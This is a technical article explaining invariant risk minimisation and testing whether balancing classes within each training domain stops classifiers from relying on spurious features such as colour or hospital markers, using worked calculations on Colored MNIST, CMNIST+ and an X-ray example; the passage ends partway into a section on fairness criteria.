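# Whether balancing classes within each training domain keeps invariant risk minimisation from using spurious features

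## Invariant risk minimisation and the idea of balancing classes

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a classifier on data from several sources, called domains (or "environments" in many papers), so that it also works on data from a new source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It penalises a classifier for using features whose relation to the label changes between domains. It is weaker when a class is common in one domain and rare in another, because a classifier can then predict the label by identifying which domain an example came from. An obvious remedy is to balance the classes within each domain before training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried this on coloured digits in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* and saw no improvement. Few other experiments test this directly,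 and most of those use synthetic data.

### Why ordinary training picks up the background

In the standard example, a network learns to distinguish cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows in the training set stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has learned to classify the landscape rather than the animal. The background is a spurious feature, which means that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label can change in a new domain.

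By its own training objective the network has done well. Most classifiers come from empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data and looks for the predictor f with the lowest average loss:

minimise over f: Σₑ Rᵉ(f)

Here Rᵉ(f), the risk, is the average loss of f on domain e. Any feature that lowers the sum is worth using, whether it is stable or accidental. The actual goal, however, is a low risk in the worst domain the classifier might meet, including domains that nobody has sampled yet.

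Data from several domains can help with that goal. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs between them, whereas the shape of a cow does not. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling all the data together, as is common, discards this information.

### The IRM objective

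IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into a set of features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction. The training problem is then:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)
subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training domain e

IRM has the same objective as ERM but adds a constraint. Once Φ has fixed the features, the same classifier must be the best possible in each domain separately. A representation that kept the grass would violate this constraint, because the best way to predict from grass differs between the two countries.

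For squared error and cross-entropy, the two usual losses, the best prediction at a representation value h is the average label among the examples with that value. A single classifier can therefore be optimal everywhere only if those averages agree:

E[Y | Φ(X) = h, domain e] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, domain e′]

for every pair of domains and every h that occurs in both. This is the invariance condition. With two classes the average label fixes the whole label distribution, so the condition comes to this: the label is independent of the domain once the representation is known. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, write it as P(Y | Φ(X), e) = P(Y | Φ(X), e′), and Guo and colleagues treat it as a necessary condition for any solution of IRM. Where a value h occurs in only one domain there is nothing to compare, and the condition holds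 by default.

The constrained problem is hard to solve, because checking each constraint means running another optimisation inside the first. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1]² }

In this version Φ is the entire predictor and its output is already the prediction. The classifier w has shrunk to a single number, fixed at 1, which multiplies that output. Fixing it costs nothing in principle, since doubling Φ and halving w leaves every prediction as it was. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts against the ordinary loss, and λ = 0 gives back ERM. The slope is the derivative of a domain's risk with respect to w. If it is zero, no small rescaling of the predictions would lower the loss in that domain; if it is not, stronger or weaker predictions would fit the domain better.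 Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, read the penalty in the same way, as a measure of how far Φ could improve by locally rescaling itself. (With more than two classes they multiply each output by its own w, and the penalty becomes the squared length of a gradient.)

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a synthetic task made from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the noisy label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but much worse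 in the test domain.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM loses almost 17 points of accuracy in training and gains about 50 in the test domain. It is still noticeably less accurate than a network trained without colour.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the task to predicting a label from two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour. The label and both bits are each +1 or −1. Under squared loss, ERM outputs 0.89 when both bits are +1, but −0.31 if the colour bit changes to −1. Its prediction always has the same sign as the colour bit, so it is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain.

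The two bits also make the IRMv1 penalty easy to compute. Take a predictor that outputs c times the colour bit. The slope of its loss is c² − 0.6c in the domain with 80% agreement and c² − 0.8c in the domain with 90%. The slope is zero at c = 0.6 in the first domain and at c = 0.8 in the second, but only c = 0, which predicts nothing, makes it zero in both. For a predictor that outputs c times the digit bit, the slope is c² − 0.5c in both domains. IRM selects this predictor with c = 0.5, where the penalty is zero and the prediction is still useful.

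Choe and colleagues reran the experiment and got a similar result, with IRMv1 reaching 66.2% test accuracy. They also varied the gap in colour agreement between the training domains. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever there was a gap, rose above chance once the gap reached 5 percentage points, and kept improving as it widened. In a text version of the task, which replaced colour with the final punctuation mark, IRMv1 scored 61.4% in the reversed domain and ERM scored 30.4%.

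The theory is less encouraging than these experiments. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that solving the full two-level problem minimises the worst-domain risk, but only under certain conditions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show for a linear model that IRM discards the unstable features if there are more training domains than dimensions of such features, and otherwise relies on them. Kamath and colleagues found two-bit domains in which the fixed-scalar constraint behind IRMv1 yields a predictor worse than ERM's, although the original IRM problem has a good solution. Researchers are still extending the method. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) starts from the case where examples have no domain labels.

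### When class proportions differ between domains

As Guo and colleagues note, the domains in Colored MNIST all have the same proportions of the two labels. The same is true of the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, which draws the label with one fixed probability in every domain. In real data, label proportions usually differ between domains.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. At hospital A, which takes referrals, 90% of the patients are ill; at hospital B, which screens the general public, 10% are. Hospital A's scanner prints a small letter in the corner of each image. The letter has no medical meaning, but the rule "letter means ill, no letter means healthy" is right for 90% of the 2,000 patients. The same rule is useless at a third hospital. Any other feature that identifies the hospital, such as the image's contrast or how the patient stands, would work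 just as well as the letter.

IRM allows this rule. If the representation is domain identity (here, which hospital the image came from), no value occurs at both hospitals, so the invariance condition holds trivially. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero. A predictor that gives every patient at A a 90% chance of illness and every patient at B a 10% chance is correct on average at each hospital, so no rescaling would improve it.

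IRM can penalise a genuine sign of disease more than a spurious one. For example, a shadow on the lung might appear in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Among patients with the shadow, 96% are ill at A but only 25% at B, because illness is much more common at A. A representation made of the shadow alone therefore breaks the invariance condition, so IRM penalises it but does not penalise the letter in the corner.

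The example resembles real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. (AUC is the chance that a random ill patient ranks above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network could also correctly identify the hospital from the image for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's.

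### Balancing the classes inside each domain

Per-domain class balancing changes the training data so that every domain has the same class proportions. One way to do this is resampling. At hospital A, which has 900 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, one could include each healthy patient nine times or keep only 100 of the ill patients. Guo and colleagues oversampled the rarer class in each domain.

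The other way is to keep every example once and multiply its loss by a weight:

weight of an example with label y in domain e = P(y) / P(y|e)

Each example of class y in domain e gets the weight P(y)/P(y|e), where P(y) is the class's share of the whole training set and P(y|e) is its share of the domain. The weight is below 1 if the class is more common in the domain than in the whole training set, and above 1 if it is less common. The weighted share of class y is then P(y|e) × P(y)/P(y|e) = P(y) in every domain. The weights average 1 within each domain, so each domain's total weight stays the same.

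In the two-hospital data half of all patients are ill, so P(y) is 0.5 for both classes.

| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, ill | 900 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 500 |
| Hospital A, healthy | 100 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 500 |
| Hospital B, ill | 100 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 500 |
| Hospital B, healthy | 900 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 500 |

The common proportion need not be one half. If hospital A had sent 3,000 X-rays and B still 1,000, 70% of all patients would be ill, and the weights would bring both hospitals to 70%. In IRMv1, the weights enter each domain's risk Rᵉ, so they change the penalty as well as the loss.

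Balancing reduces statistical precision. The 100 healthy patients at A now carry half of that hospital's weight, which reduces the effective sample size of its 1,000 X-rays to about 360 by the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). The loss is greater when the class proportions are more extreme.

Zech and colleagues tested something close to this remedy, though with ordinary pooled training rather than IRM. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the trained network did better on new patients from those hospitals than it did after balanced training, but it did no better on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network's performance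 did not differ significantly between the training hospitals and Indiana. This is weak support for the remedy, because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, and a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

The two-hospital example is the stronger argument for balancing. Before balancing, knowing the hospital gives 90% accuracy and knowing whether there is a shadow on the lung gives only 75%, so training favours the hospital, which gives a lower loss and incurs no penalty. After balancing, at each hospital, half of the weighted patients are ill, and 75% of those with the shadow are ill. The shadow now meets the invariance condition, and the hospital alone carries no information about the label.

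## The experiment that tested the remedy: three-colour digits

The two-hospital argument for balancing is a calculation on an invented example, but Guo and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on CMNIST+ (Colored MNIST Plus), a set of coloured digits in which colour, domain and label are all correlated. When the correlations were strong, IRM classified fewer than half of the test images correctly, and balancing the classes in each domain did not help. The paper is mainly about why IRM fails. Guo and colleagues treat balancing as a simple fix to rule out, and they report the balanced runs in a few sentences and one plotted curve.

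### Two representations that satisfy the invariance condition

Guo and colleagues consider data in which the domain influences both the label and the spurious feature, as in the two-hospital example. They call this pattern strong Λ spuriousness, after the shape of its causal diagram, and sometimes strong triangle spuriousness. The domain, spurious feature and label are strongly correlated with each other in the training data, but these correlations do not hold in the test data. In CMNIST+, they are stronger than the correlation between the label and the digit's shape, the feature the network should use.

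Domain identity meets the invariance condition, as it did for the hospitals. Guo and colleagues point out that a representation that predicts the label perfectly also meets it, because the domain then adds no information about the label.

A solution of IRM must also have the lowest loss, and Guo and colleagues accept that using domain identity would not usually achieve this. In the extreme case where label and domain coincide in the training data, using domain identity does achieve the lowest loss, and so solves both the original IRM problem and the practical version.

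CMNIST+ comes close to that extreme. Class 1 makes up 90% of one training domain and 10% of the other, so a classifier that could identify the domain perfectly would be 90% accurate, with a cross-entropy loss of about 0.33. A classifier that used shape would be 75% accurate, with a loss of about 0.56. The penalty cannot make up this difference in loss, because a classifier that relies on domain identity incurs no penalty.

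### The CMNIST+ dataset

CMNIST+ uses the same handwritten digits as Colored MNIST. Digits 0 to 4 are class 1 and digits 5 to 9 are class 0, and Guo and colleagues again flip a quarter of the labels at random. They then colour each image green, blue or red with the following probabilities:

| Domain | Share of class 1 | Class | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.9 | 1 | ρ | (1 − ρ)/2 | (1 − ρ)/2 |
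| Training 1 | 0.9 | 0 | (1 − ρ)/2 | (1 − ρ)/2 | ρ |
| Training 2 | 0.1 | 1 | (1 − ρ)/2 | ρ | (1 − ρ)/2 |
| Training 2 | 0.1 | 0 | (1 − ρ)/2 | (1 − ρ)/2 | ρ |
| Test | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Test | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The number ρ sets the strength of the spurious correlations. At ρ = 1/3 the training colours would be random; Guo and colleagues use values from 0.55 to 0.9. With ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 images in each domain, the probabilities give these counts:

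| Domain | Class | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 810 | 45 | 45 |
| Training 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Training 2 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 810 |
| Test | 1 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Test | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

Colour predicts the class in the two training domains combined, where 94% of the green images and 73% of the blue ones belong to class 1, compared with 5% of the red ones. The rule "green or blue means class 1, red means class 0" is right for 92.5% of the training images but 20% of the test images. Colour also predicts the domain, since 94% of the green images come from the first training domain, while 73% of the blue and 86% of the red come from the second.

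Two colours would be enough to create the problem, but Guo and colleagues found it hard to design a two-colour test domain that would reveal the failure. If colour were unrelated to the label in the test domain, a network that relied entirely on colour would still score 50%. With three colours, they could build a test domain where the same network scores far below chance.

The two descriptions of the dataset differ in the order of two steps. In one, images are assigned to domains by the digit's true class, and then a quarter of the labels are flipped, which would lower the share of class 1 in the first domain from 90% to 70% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). In the other, the labels are flipped first and images are assigned by the flipped label, which keeps the share at 90%.

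Only the flip-first order produces the proportions in the table, but it also makes shape break the invariance condition in the unbalanced data. Under this order, 96% of the digits 0 to 4 belong to class 1 in the first training domain and 25% in the second, the same percentages as for the lung shadow in the two-hospital example. Under the assign-first order, 75% belong to class 1 in both domains, so shape meets the condition.

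### Which feature training should favour

Guo and colleagues calculated how accurate a classifier would be if it relied on a single feature and always predicted the majority class for each value of that feature. They assumed that a classifier relying on the domain would handle a test image from an unseen domain by guessing a training domain from the image's colour (green for the first, blue or red for the second) and predicting that domain's majority class. It would therefore predict class 1 for green images and class 0 for all others.

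| Accuracy | Colour | Domain guessed from colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains, ρ = 0.6 | 70.0% | 68.0% | 75% |
| Training domains, ρ = 0.7 | 77.5% | 74.8% | 75% |
| Training domains, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 81.5% | 75% |
| Training domains, ρ = 0.9 | 92.5% | 88.3% | 75% |
| Test domain, any ρ | 20% | 35% | 75% |

They use the colour column to predict what ERM will do and the domain column to predict what IRM will do. In training, colour becomes more useful than shape once ρ passes 2/3, and the guessed domain becomes more useful than shape at about 0.70. By this reasoning, above this second threshold IRM should start to ignore the digit's shape, and its score on the test domain should move towards 35%. A classifier that used both the guessed domain and the colour would also score 35% on the test domain up to ρ = 0.8, and 20% beyond it.

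The calculation replaces the true domain with a guess, which weakens the argument about the invariance condition. At ρ = 0.9 the guess is right for 88% of the training images. In the first domain, 99% of green images belong to class 1, but in the second only 10% do. A representation that records only whether an image is green therefore breaks the condition by a wide margin, although Guo and colleagues say it approximately satisfies it. The original form of IRM would rule this representation out.

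The practical form, IRMv1, is easier to satisfy. Take labels of +1 and −1 and squared loss, as in the earlier two-bit calculation, and let a predictor output a for green images and b for all others. At ρ = 0.9 the slopes of its loss in the two training domains are:

first domain: 0.815a² + 0.185b² − 0.805a + 0.005b
second domain: 0.05a² + 0.95b² + 0.04a + 0.76b

Both slopes are zero at about a = 0.87 and b = −0.69, so this predictor incurs no penalty. Its mean squared error is about 0.40. A predictor that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to the digit's shape also incurs no penalty, but its error is 0.75. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the predictor that uses green, whatever the penalty weight. The diagnosis thus holds for the method that people train, at least under squared loss, even though colour identifies the domain only imperfectly.

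### Why the original Colored MNIST does not show the failure

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) lists Colored MNIST among the most commonly used benchmarks for IRM, so a weakness that tests on this dataset cannot reveal could go unnoticed for some time.

Guo and colleagues give two reasons why Colored MNIST does not expose this problem. Its training domains have equal class proportions, and they have similar colours. In fact, exactly half of the images in each training domain are green, so colour alone carries no information about the domain. This is because the stronger link between colour and label in one domain adds as many green images to one class as it removes from the other. In CMNIST+ at ρ = 0.9, by contrast, 82% of the images in the first domain are green and 5% in the second.

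To see how the failure develops, they trained IRM on a series of datasets between the two. A weight w mixes the colour probabilities:

P(colour | label, domain) = w · P(CMNIST+) + (1 − w) · P(Colored MNIST)

They also set the share of class 1 in the first training domain to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and to one minus that value in the second. The training data are the same as Colored MNIST's when w = 0 and the share is 0.5, and the same as CMNIST+'s when w = 1 and the share is 0.9. IRM's accuracy on the test sets of both datasets fell gradually as the training data became more like CMNIST+.

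The series with a share of 0.5 is relevant to balancing because its training domains have equal class proportions from the start. At w = 1, it amounts to CMNIST+ with balanced classes, without any oversampling. Guo and colleagues describe the overall decline in the text but show the separate series only in a plot, so it is unclear from the text how much of the decline comes from the class proportions and how much from the colours.

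### Training and results

For the main experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the original experiment's three-layer network with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They chose it because it has enough capacity to learn any of the correlations in the data. They set aside 20% of the images from the training domains for validation, kept the model with the lowest validation loss in each run, and averaged the test accuracy over 10 runs.

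The hyperparameter search covered penalty weights in powers of ten from 1 to 10⁸, with the penalty switched on after 200, 400 or 600 training steps. Delaying the penalty made it possible to examine a hypothesis from earlier work that IRM works by removing spurious features that ordinary training has already learned. An oracle trained and tested on grayscale images gives the accuracy the network can reach from shape alone.

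Guo and colleagues selected models without using any images from the test domain. This is the right rule for a method that has to work on unseen domains, but it gives little protection against selecting a model that relies on colour. The validation images come from the same two domains as the training images, and colour is just as useful for classifying them. Guo and colleagues include the penalty in the validation loss in the hope of selecting models that use shape, but the calculation above shows that a model can rely on colour without incurring the penalty.

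Average test accuracy at the three highest values of ρ was as follows:

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (grayscale) | 73.10% | 73.49% | 73.58% |
| IRM | 47.01% | 37.81% | 36.31% |
| ERM | 30.16% | 27.83% | 24.61% |

IRM still beats ERM by 10 to 17 points, but random guessing would beat both, since the test domain has equal numbers of the two classes. The oracle stays at 73%, so the digits themselves did not become harder to classify. At ρ = 0.9, the results are close to the predicted 35% for IRM and 20% for ERM. At ρ = 0.8, IRM is 12 points above its prediction, so the networks were probably still using shape to some extent.

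Guo and colleagues report that balancing the classes did not mitigate the failure at ρ = 0.8 and above. In the main text they describe no improvement over ordinary IRM, and in the appendix they call the balanced version worse. They attribute this to colour, which still predicts the class inside each domain after balancing.

They give the balanced accuracies only as a curve, so the size of the effect is hard to state. They describe the balanced networks as "slightly" above 20%, the score of a classifier that uses colour alone, but they use the same word for the gap between ordinary IRM and 35%, which is 12 points at ρ = 0.8. For other methods on the same data they report standard deviations between 2.5 and 13 points, so a small difference between balanced and ordinary IRM could be noise. It is therefore safer to conclude that balancing failed to fix IRM than that it made IRM worse.

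The strength of the evidence from the balanced runs also depends on whether Guo and colleagues flipped the labels or assigned the domains first. If they flipped the labels first, balancing makes shape satisfy the invariance condition, and the experiment is a fair test of the remedy. If they assigned the domains first, balancing makes shape violate that condition. Among the digits 0 to 4, the proportion in class 1 changes from 75% in both training domains to 56% in the first and 88% in the second. Balancing would then push IRM to discard shape, and a poor result would be much weaker evidence against balancing in general.

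The paper by Guo and colleagues appears to have remained a preprint, as its Microsoft Research listing gives no journal or conference. Two of its four authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the other two did part of the work there as interns. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the balanced runs.

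## Why balancing the classes leaves a shortcut open

Guo and colleagues explain the failure of balancing by repeating their accuracy calculation for CMNIST+ with equal class proportions in each domain. At ρ = 0.9 they give these figures:

| Feature used | Training, original | Test, original | Training, balanced | Test, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.5% | 20% | 92.5% | 20% |
| Domain | 88.3% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
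| Domain and colour | 88.3% | 20% | 92.5% | 20% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Once each class makes up half of every domain, a classifier that uses only the domain is right half the time, so balancing removes the shortcut it targets. But colour still predicts the class as well as before, both alone and combined with the domain. Guo and colleagues therefore expected an IRM network trained on balanced domains to infer the domain from the colour, then predict the class from the colour and the inferred domain. By this reasoning, balancing lowers a network's score in the test domain from 35% to 20% if the network doesn't use shape.

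The 88.3% for the classifier that uses domain and colour together looks like a mistake. Under the rules in the paper's appendix, at ρ = 0.9 this classifier predicts class 1 for green and blue images and class 0 for red ones. The colour classifier does the same, so both should reach 92.5%. This doesn't affect the balanced figures.

The 50% for the domain applies to the true domain, but a network has to infer the domain from the image, and in CMNIST+ the main clue is the colour. After balancing, 90.5% of the green images come from the first training domain and 90.5% of the blue ones from the second, while the red ones come equally from both. About 95% of the red images belong to class 0. A network that kept only the confidence of its domain prediction would therefore still predict the class well, since nearly all the low-confidence images would be in class 0.

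### Two kinds of independence

Balancing makes the label independent of the domain:

P(Y | e) = P(Y) for every training domain e

The invariance condition instead requires independence once the representation is known:

P(Y | Φ(X), e) = P(Y | Φ(X)) for every training domain e

The two statements look similar, but neither implies the other. A two-colour dataset that Guo and colleagues sketch in their appendix shows the difference. In its first domain, 90% of the class 1 images and 10% of the class 0 images are green, and in its second domain these percentages are reversed. With balanced classes and 1,000 images in each domain, the counts are:

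| Domain | Class | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 450 | 50 |
| Training 1 | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 50 | 450 |
| Training 2 | 0 | 450 | 50 |

Neither the domain nor the colour alone helps predict the class, since half of the images in each domain and half of the images of each colour, green or red, belong to class 1. Using the domain and colour together gives 90% accuracy.

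Now suppose each image also carries a mark that identifies its domain, like the scanner's letter on the X-rays. A network can learn that green means class 1 when the first mark is present and class 0 when the second is. The mark doesn't predict the class on its own, but it does when combined with the colour. IRM allows this rule because no combination of mark and colour occurs in both domains.

Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of independence are related. For a representation value h in domain e, the odds of class 1 against class 0 are a product of two ratios:

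P(Y=1 | h, e) / P(Y=0 | h, e) = [P(Y=1 | e) / P(Y=0 | e)] × [P(h | Y=1, e) / P(h | Y=0, e)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds of class 1 in the domain as a whole. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common h is in class 1 than in class 0. With two classes, the invariance condition requires their product to be the same in every domain where h occurs.

Balancing makes the class odds the same in every training domain. It doesn't change the likelihood ratios within a domain, because all images of one class in that domain get the same weight. After balancing, a representation therefore meets the invariance condition exactly when its likelihood ratios agree across the training domains. Both the digit's shape and a spurious feature such as colour can meet this condition.

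### Red or not red

CMNIST+ has a colour feature of this kind. The counts below follow by arithmetic from the published colour probabilities, with ρ = 0.9, balanced classes and 1,000 images in each domain:

| Domain | Class | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 450 | 25 | 25 |
| Training 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 450 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 25 | 450 | 25 |
| Training 2 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 450 |

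A representation that distinguished all three colours would break the invariance condition, because 95% of the green images belong to class 1 in the first domain and only 50% in the second. Blue has the same problem in reverse. But a network can avoid this by treating green and blue as the same colour, so that its representation records only whether an image is red.

| Value | Class 1 in training 1 | Class 1 in training 2 | Class 1 in the test domain |
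|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 25 of 475 (5.3%) | 25 of 475 (5.3%) | 80% |
| Not red | 475 of 525 (90.5%) | 475 of 525 (90.5%) | 20% |

The percentages are identical in the two training domains, so this representation meets the invariance condition exactly. Guo and colleagues report matching values in their appendix. After balancing, the probability of class 1 is 0.053 for a red image in either training domain, and 0.905 for a green or blue image in the two domains combined.

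A rule that predicts class 1 for every image that is not red classifies 92.5% of the training images correctly, but only 20% of the test images. Classifying by shape is correct for 75% of the training images. IRM selects the colour rule over shape because its cross-entropy loss is lower, at about 0.26 compared with 0.56. IRMv1 does not penalise the colour rule, because a network that outputs the correct probability for red images and for non-red images is calibrated in both domains.

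The same calculation works for other values of ρ. A class 1 image is not red with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and a class 0 image is red with probability ρ. With equal classes, the training accuracy of the rule is the average of the two:

½ × (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ × ρ = (1 + 3ρ)/4

Colour alone predicts the label with 70% accuracy at ρ = 0.6, 85% at ρ = 0.8 and 92.5% at ρ = 0.9, the same figures that Guo and colleagues give. When ρ is above 2/3, colour is more accurate than shape, which is 75% accurate. An IRM network trained on balanced classes can then lower its loss by switching from shape to colour, as an ERM network can, without incurring any penalty.

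In the unbalanced data, "red or not red" does not meet the condition. Class 1 makes up 33% of the red images in the first domain and 0.6% in the second. For the other images, the shares are 99% and 51%. The original form of IRM would therefore reject this representation before balancing and accept it afterwards. In this dataset, balancing removes the shortcut through domain identity but allows one through colour.

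### A shortcut without domain identity

In both training domains, 47.5% of the balanced images are red, so knowing whether an image is red gives no information about its domain. The shortcut "red or not red" therefore overlaps completely between domains. This qualifies Guo and colleagues' argument that networks get around IRM by learning representations that do not overlap between domains.

Their two-step classifier makes the same predictions. It assigns green images to the first domain and blue images to the second, and predicts class 1 for both. It predicts class 0 for red images whatever the domain. Guo and colleagues are right that colour still predicts the class after balancing, but the network can use colour without inferring the domain, since leaving out that step changes none of the predictions.

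The problem lies in the choice of training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues say that IRM needs sufficiently diverse training domains, and their guarantee for linear models includes a formal version of this requirement. In CMNIST+, the probabilities of green and blue within each class differ greatly between the two training domains, but the probability of red within each class is the same in both. Comparing these domains therefore gives no evidence that the relationship between red and the class can change.

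Kamath and colleagues studied when a predictor that is invariant across the training domains is also invariant across new ones. They treat domains as points in a continuous family and show that even infinitely many training domains from one part of the family may not be enough to ensure this, because the family can behave differently elsewhere. But if the probabilities vary analytically (so smoothly that their values on any small stretch determine them everywhere) and there are finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two training domains are enough for the original form of IRM.

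The balanced training domains of CMNIST+ would be an exception to "almost any" in a family that also included the test domain, because red has exactly the same probabilities in both training domains. So the exact result depends on how Guo and colleagues built the dataset. In real data, a spurious feature would rarely have exactly the same probabilities at two hospitals. If the probabilities were only close, the original constraint would rule the feature out, but IRMv1 would penalise it only slightly, and whether the network used it would depend on the penalty weight.

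A stricter constraint would not help here. Kamath and colleagues consider requiring the joint distribution of label and representation to be the same in every domain, but they reject this as too strict for some problems, since no representation can satisfy it when the class proportions differ. Balancing the classes makes the constraint satisfiable, but "red or not red" then satisfies it too, because this feature and the label have the same joint distribution in both training domains. A penalty that compares only these distributions therefore cannot detect that the feature is spurious.

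One could instead change the domains. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes EIIL, a method that ignores any given domain labels and makes its own division of the training data. It first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for the division into two groups on which that classifier most strongly violates the invariance condition, and runs IRM or a similar method on those groups. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that relies entirely on a two-valued spurious feature, the division with the strongest violation separates the examples where the feature agrees with the label from those where it disagrees.

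With the red rule as the reference, this division would split balanced CMNIST+ into the 92.5% of images that the rule classifies correctly and the 7.5% that it doesn't. "Not red" would mean class 1 in the first group and class 0 in the second, so IRM could no longer use it. This ideal case depends on the first classifier having learned the right spurious feature. When Guo and colleagues ran EIIL on CMNIST+, test accuracy was 41% to 43% at ρ = 0.8 and above, still worse than guessing.

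### What balancing repairs

Balancing nevertheless affects whether shape, the feature the network should use, can meet the invariance condition. Guo and colleagues say that shape meets it in CMNIST+, where the classes are balanced, but cannot meet it in the unbalanced data.

With a quarter of the labels flipped, a relation between shape and label that was the same in every domain would put 75% of the digits 0 to 4 and 25% of the digits 5 to 9 in class 1 everywhere. Let q be the share of digits 0 to 4 in a domain. The share of class 1 in that domain would then be:

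P(Y=1 | e) = 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the share of class 1 has to lie between 25% and 75%. No mixture of digits could produce the shares of 90% and 10% found in the two training domains, so the relation between shape and label must differ between the domains.

In their appendix, Guo and colleagues flip the labels before assigning images to domains, which is consistent with these shares. The assignment then depends only on the flipped label, so shape is independent of the domain within each class. In both domains, about 75% of class 1 images and about 25% of class 0 images show a digit from 0 to 4. The likelihood ratio for these digits is therefore 3 in both domains, while the class odds are 9 in the first and 1/9 in the second.

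| Digit | Class 1 in training 1, original | Class 1 in training 2, original | Class 1 in either domain, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 96% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 to 9 | 75% | 4% | 25% |

Before balancing, a digit from 5 to 9 in the first domain has the probability of belonging to class 1 that a digit from 0 to 4 should have. Balancing makes the class odds equal, so shape meets the invariance condition again. Without balancing, the original form of IRM would reject a representation based on shape alone.

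The repair matters less for IRMv1, which does not penalise a predictor that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to shape, even in the unbalanced data. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, rewrite the IRMv1 constraint as an equality. With squared loss and labels of +1 and −1, the average of prediction times label must equal the average squared prediction in each domain. For the shape predictor, both averages are 0.25 in every domain, whatever the class proportions.

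The obstacle that balancing is meant to remove is therefore largely absent from the version of IRM that people train. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues saw no benefit from balancing.

Restoring shape does not stop a network from using colour, because it can use both. In the balanced data, a representation that records the digit group and whether the image is red also meets the invariance condition. At ρ = 0.9, knowing that an image is not red multiplies the odds of class 1 by 9.5, and knowing that it is red divides them by 18. Shape only multiplies or divides them by 3. A digit from 5 to 9 that is not red still has a 76% chance of belonging to class 1, and a digit from 0 to 4 that is red has a 14% chance. The best predictor from both features therefore assigns every image to the same class as colour alone would, and scores 20% in the test domain. Colour outweighs shape for every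 image once ρ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

### When a feature needs balanced classes

Research on algorithmic fairness has studied the same conflict, with groups of people in place of domains. A score satisfies sufficiency if the outcome is independent of the group once the score is known, and separation if the score is independent of the group once the outcome is known. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett match sufficiency to calibration within each subgroup and separation to equalised odds, or equal error rates across groups, for binary classifiers. Creager and colleagues point out that the invariance condition is closely related to sufficiency.

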